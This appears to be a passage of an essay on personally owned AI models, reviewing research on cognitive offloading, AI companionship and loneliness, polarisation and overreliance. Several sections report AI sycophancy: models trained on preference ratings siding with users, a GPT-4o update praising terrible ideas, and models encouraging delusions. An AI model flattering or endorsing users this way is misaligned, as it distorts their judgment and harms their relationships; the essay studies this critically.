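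DNA screening is also a good test of Verdon's claim that preventing the worst outcomes means preventing the best ones. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse to send a stranger the genes of a deadly virus and still fill orders from thousands of ordinary laboratories. Some researchers would face delays, and a few might give up on useful work. But it is very unlikely that most great inventions in biology depend on unrestricted sales of smallpox genes.

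Police will sometimes need to look at what a suspect has done with a model at home. RUSI wants Britain to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before serious criminals use such models routinely. Requiring an officer to have a warrant and a specific reason to suspect Marta would be close to how the police already treat a computer or a filing cabinet. The danger Verdon describes would begin if the law required her AI to report on her constantly, even when she wasn't suspected of anything.

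## What do personal models do to thinking and relationships?

Many owners of a personal AI will use it for homework, advice and company, perhaps for decades. Almost none of the research on how this affects people covers models that users own. Most studies have looked at rented chatbots or ones the researchers set up themselves, usually for a month or less. A model run at home answers questions in much the same way, so the findings are still useful, but they can't show what difference ownership makes.

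### Working without the AI

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing a mental task to a tool. Writing a shopping list is an example, and hardly anyone thinks it does harm. AI is more worrying because it can take over almost any mental task, including the ones people need to practise.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments on 1,222 Americans. In the first two, everyone solved fraction problems, and some had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had been given the right answers. After 11 or 12 problems the AI disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment used much the same design for reading comprehension. People could skip any problem.

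| Experiment | People analysed | Correct after losing the AI | Correct without ever having it | Skipped after losing the AI | Skipped without ever having it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Researchers often express such gaps as an effect size:

effect size = difference between the groups' averages ÷ standard deviation

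Effect sizes here are in standard deviations, which measure how much people vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For correct answers, the effect sizes in the three experiments were 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42. The first is probably too high, because Liu and colleagues left out people who had failed most of the early problems, and weak students with the AI could pass that filter by copying its answers. The second experiment is the fairest of the three because it tested everybody beforehand, and its difference in skipping could easily be due to chance.

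How people used the AI seemed to matter a lot. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers. They later got 65 per cent of the problems right, while those who asked for hints got 76 per cent, about the same as people who had never had the AI. People chose for themselves what to ask for, so the two groups may have differed in some other way, though they had done about equally well on the first test.

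These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and people were paid the same whether they were right or wrong. The effect may be a brief period of adjustment. The experiments don't show whether it lasts until the next day or builds up over years.

### Learning with it and from it

In November 2026 Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University published a review of AI in education. They found strong evidence about cause and effect in only 52 of the 1,686 papers they collected. They concluded that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than when it does the work for them, although neither kind of use has consistent results.

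In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported on nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4. An ordinary chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48 per cent, but in an exam without it they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave teachers' hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In 2026 Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it. Those with AI knew more than those without, both immediately and a week later, and the gains lasted better among students who had used it for explanations than for drafting.

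Giving hints does not always work best. Walker and colleagues also describe an experiment on 199 college students in which those who got the correct answer and an explanation right away did better than those whose chatbot made them work through hints first. Students often enjoyed using AI even when they learned no more from it, so their enthusiasm is a poor guide to how much they learned. No study in the review showed whether the gains last for months or years.

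In "Your Brain on ChatGPT" (2025), a much smaller but far more famous study, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT users had the weakest connections between brain regions, and most of them couldn't accurately quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. Only 18 people returned for the final session, in which they swapped methods. The weaker connections may just mean that the ChatGPT users were working less hard. The study is reasonable evidence that people remember little of an essay they didn't really write, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT damages the brain.

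Skilled people may also lose some of their ability when they rely on AI. In a 2025 paper, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had started using AI (not a chatbot) to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22 per cent of those they examined without it afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload might explain some of the drop.

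Marta learned to cook long before she had an AI, so if she forgot how to plan a week's meals, she could probably relearn it. But if the kitchen AI checks every label for gluten, her son may never learn to do it himself, and he may not be able to tell whether the biscuits at a friend's house contain it.

### Why models take their user's side

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, comes partly from how developers train chatbots. They show people pairs of answers, ask which one they prefer, and train a second model to give each answer a score. The scores should satisfy

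probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where a and b are the scores of the two answers. Suppose two answers are equally useful, but one agrees with the user and 60 per cent of people prefer it. Its score will be about 0.4 higher. The developer then adjusts the chatbot's weights so that it produces higher-scoring answers. The 40 per cent who liked the franker answer don't get it 40 per cent of the time. Agreement now scores better for everybody, and with enough training the chatbot may agree nearly always.

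Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's standard model at the time, based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began to praise terrible ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said that the ratings had weakened the part of the training that limited flattery.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers. On everyday requests for advice, the humans endorsed what the person had done or planned 39 per cent of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer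 51 per cent of the time. Choosing only posts that readers had condemned makes the humans look stricter than they are, but an adviser who sides with the writer in half of such cases is still not much use as a judge.

Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a franker one. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic model rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two further experiments with imagined quarrels. It made no clear difference whether the advice sounded warm or mechanical, or whether people thought it came from a human. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were keener to use it again. The experiments measured only what people intended to do, so some may still have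 apologised later.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) surveyed Americans who use AI companions and found that more than a third thought their bot agreed with them too much.

### Company and loneliness

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. According to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026), 33 per cent had used AI for company, rising to 50 per cent among those who used AI daily. They generally kept up friendships too, since 93 per cent had a close friend they saw in person.

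Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* reports that young people who used AI for company had about 70 per cent higher odds of being very lonely than those who didn't, after researchers adjusted for other factors. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so the increase in likelihood is smaller than 70 per cent. If 25 per cent of the other young people were very lonely, about 36 per cent of those who used AI for company would be.

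The survey can't show why, because lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may cause both. The researchers also didn't choose people at random in 14 of the countries, so the percentages may not apply to all young people there.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots most intensively at the time of the second survey spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. The links were weak, and how much someone used chatbots at the start did not directly predict how they felt a year later. Because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, it is unclear which changed first.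 Someone who became depressed that year might have stopped seeing friends and then turned to the chatbot.

Experiments are better at separating cause from effect, but their results differ. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment on 296 students in their first term at university. Each day for two weeks, students in one group texted another student, those in a second group chatted with a supportive AI, and those in a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely.

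The comparison was demanding for the chatbot because, according to the review, the paired students had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. But a fellow student can also introduce you to other people or become a friend, which is an advantage rather than a flaw in the experiment.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compared people who gave up AI for 14 days with people who gave it up for only one. The 14-day group became less lonely and spent more time socialising. People in such an experiment know what they have given up and may expect to feel better. They also gave up all AI, so the result doesn't separate the effect of losing a companion from that of losing, say, a homework helper.

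Perhaps the best evidence comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 Americans to talk about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks, or to have no AI. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group (an effect size of 0.20). They did not see other people any less, but they felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, and this seemed to account for much of their lower satisfaction.

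The drop is small, and three weeks is a short time. But this AI forgot each conversation when it ended. One that remembered ten years of Marta's life might make her feel much better understood, and nobody has measured the effects of that.

### What ownership would change

Companies that rent out chatbots want customers to come back. In a blog post for Union Square Ventures, the venture investors Weinberg and Hawes argue that a promise not to exploit users isn't enough, because companies have too much to gain from selling attention and data. They noted that OpenAI had so far resisted advertising. In early 2026, the company began testing ads in ChatGPT and promised that they would not influence the answers.

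A flat monthly fee is less of a problem, since a customer who chats for hours costs the company more than one who asks a single question. But the company still wants customers to renew, so it has a reason to make them fond of its model.

If Marta runs the model herself, nobody earns more when she confides in it at midnight, and no manufacturer can pay to have it recommend stock cubes. This is probably the clearest benefit of ownership in this part of the debate. Gwern goes further, saying that a guardian angel, his proposed model of one person, should take up as little of its owner's time as possible. Each interruption means either that it should have known the answer already or that it has failed to do some of the work.

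A model can still flatter its owner when no company has a motive to make it do so. Seven of the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested were open-weight, so an owner who downloaded one would also get its tendency to flatter. She could train it out, but many people wouldn't want to. Marta likes being flattered, which is why a company's model flatters her, and she would still like it from a model of her own. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

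People can feel strongly about losing a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company quickly brought it back for paying customers. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. People who owned the weights could have kept it forever, which would have been a kindness to those who valued it as a companion but might have been a disaster for those whose delusions it was encouraging.

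A company can also respond when its users are in trouble. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. It had retrained the model to respond better, and the change reached everyone at once. If the models ran on home computers, nobody could count such conversations or fix the models. But company safeguards sometimes fail badly, and some people will admit to despair only if they're sure that no company is listening. A parent might reasonably give up those safeguards for the sake of her own privacy but refuse to do so for her 14-year-old.

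### A model with one teacher

A rented model learns from the approval of many people. Most of their individual mistakes cancel out, but their shared weakness for praise does not. When a model keeps learning from Marta alone, no other users' feedback offsets her mistakes.

Suppose Marta believes that her sister never helps with their elderly mother. She argues this at length in messages to friends, and her personal model has been trained on all of them. Her sister drives their mother to the hospital on Thursdays, but Marta doesn't write about that, so it isn't in the training data. If Marta asks the model who is being unfair, it will give a better-written version of her own answer, because it was trained to predict her.

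Gwern's plan to have several copies ask the owner when they disagree would not catch a grievance that all of them have learned, because they would agree with each other and not ask.

Gwern wants a guardian angel to help people develop their ideals and character, and warns against settling for "mediocrity and stasis". But he also wants the owner to be free from anyone else's guidance, including a company's terms of service or appeals to social harmony. So Marta decides whether the angel ever challenges her. Some people would ask it to. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

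Owners have an easy remedy that Gwern doesn't mention. Marta still has the original file, so she can put the same question to a copy of the model that hasn't been adapted to her. That copy will have its own biases, but it won't start out slanted against her sister.

### Would neighbours still agree on the facts?

Verdon fears that one company's model could become everybody's source of truth. That would be much less likely if every household had its own model, but neighbours might lose a source they had in common. Suppose the council wants to close the road outside the school to cars. Marta is in favour and her neighbour is against. Each asks a model that has learned over years what its owner finds convincing, and each gets three real studies that support the owner's view. Neither answer is false, but Marta and her neighbour both arrive at the council meeting more certain than before.

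Some evidence supports this worry. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left people with more extreme political views. An AI that doesn't share its user's opinions can have the opposite effect. In a study published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans each discuss with GPT-4 Turbo a conspiracy theory they believed, and instructed the model to argue against it. Participants' belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. A model that had learned to think like the participants would presumably have argued less effectively.

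But people have made similar predictions about social media, and the evidence for those is mixed. Before the 2020 American election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues worked with Meta to show about 23,000 Facebook users roughly a third less content from like-minded sources. After three months, they found no measurable effect on the users' polarisation. A personal model would be a more intimate influence than a news feed because it answers back, but people would still talk to colleagues, watch the news and notice whether the road outside the school is quieter.

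A single shared model has its own danger, because its mistakes mislead everyone at once. Suppose 101 households vote on whether the river is safe to swim in. If they all ask the same model and it is right 90 per cent of the time, the vote will be right 90 per cent of the time. If each household has a model that is right only 60 per cent of the time, but the models make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. This is the best argument for Verdon's many minds, but it depends heavily on the mistakes being independent. Personal models that started from the same popular open-weight file will share that file's mistakes. If they have also absorbed their owners' politics, models whose owners have similar politics will share further mistakes.

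Gwern suggests letting people delegate politics to their angels, personal models that could follow every vote and consult their owners only when unsure. This might give busy people a voice in decisions they now ignore. But people sometimes change their minds by sitting through a meeting, and those who sent an angel to represent their existing views would miss that chance.

### Relying on it too much

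Buterin runs his own models and still worries about relying too much on automated systems. Keeping a model on his own laptop protects his privacy, but he can still let it do his thinking. In the podcast episode *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discuss the risks of overreliance and why learning and thinking for oneself may become more important as AI improves.

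Gwern complains that his peers are eager to hand all their thinking and writing to chatbots "unworthy of that trust". His remedy is mainly a more trustworthy model, to which he would hand over even more. He imagines publishing one to three pieces a day that the model has written almost entirely, after spending up to 160 minutes reading and checking each. That may suit someone who has already written millions of words, but people who work out what they think by writing would lose the part of the work they most needed to do.

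The closest e/acc comes to a reply is Verdon's remark to Fridman that people give up a bit of agency in return for much more leverage. On this view, the experiments on offloading test the wrong thing, because they measure what people can do without AI, and in future people will rarely be without it. Few adults, for example, mind being slow at long division. Liu and colleagues would answer that children who never master fractions can't go on to algebra, and so won't know what to ask an AI for or whether its answer makes sense.

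Verdon's reply is stronger if the user owns the model. Depending on a rented assistant is risky because a company or a government can take it away, as happened to Fable's customers. A model on Marta's own machine is more like a pair of glasses, which she can safely rely on every day as long as she looks after them. She would still have to judge whether its advice was good, and she might lose that skill without noticing.

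Verdon's complaint about slot machines and TikTok would apply just as well to a companion that flatters its owner. But his programme lets owners choose their companion, and the little evidence there is suggests that most would choose one that flatters them.

### The missing experiment

To learn how owning a model affects people, researchers would have to give participants the same open-weight model in the same app and vary two things separately. The first is whether the model is controlled by its user or by a company that may adjust it to keep people coming back. The second is whether its weights stay fixed, with a file of notes, or keep changing as the person uses it. This would require four groups, plus a fifth with no AI. Comparing today's ChatGPT with home models wouldn't isolate the effect of ownership, because the home models are weaker and the people who run them are unusual.

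Over 20 daily sessions, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) randomly varied whether an AI was personalised and how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, but not who owned the AI.

The new experiment should last at least a year. It should test what people can do a week after losing the AI, as well as a minute after. It should also ask their friends and relatives how they behave, since someone whose AI always agrees with her is a poor witness to whether she has become harder to live with. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a given effect, researchers need roughly

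people per group = 16 ÷ (effect size)²

Detecting an effect of 0.20, like the one Ibrahim and colleagues found on social satisfaction, would take 400 people in each of the five groups, or 2,000 in all. If the same share dropped out as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the researchers would have to start with about 5,400.

Ownership would be a good remedy if people became more certain and less willing to apologise only when a company controlled the model. But if these changes occurred whenever a model kept learning from one person, whoever controlled it, that learning, the feature Verdon most wants, would be the cause. Marta would then do better with a model with fixed weights and a file of notes.
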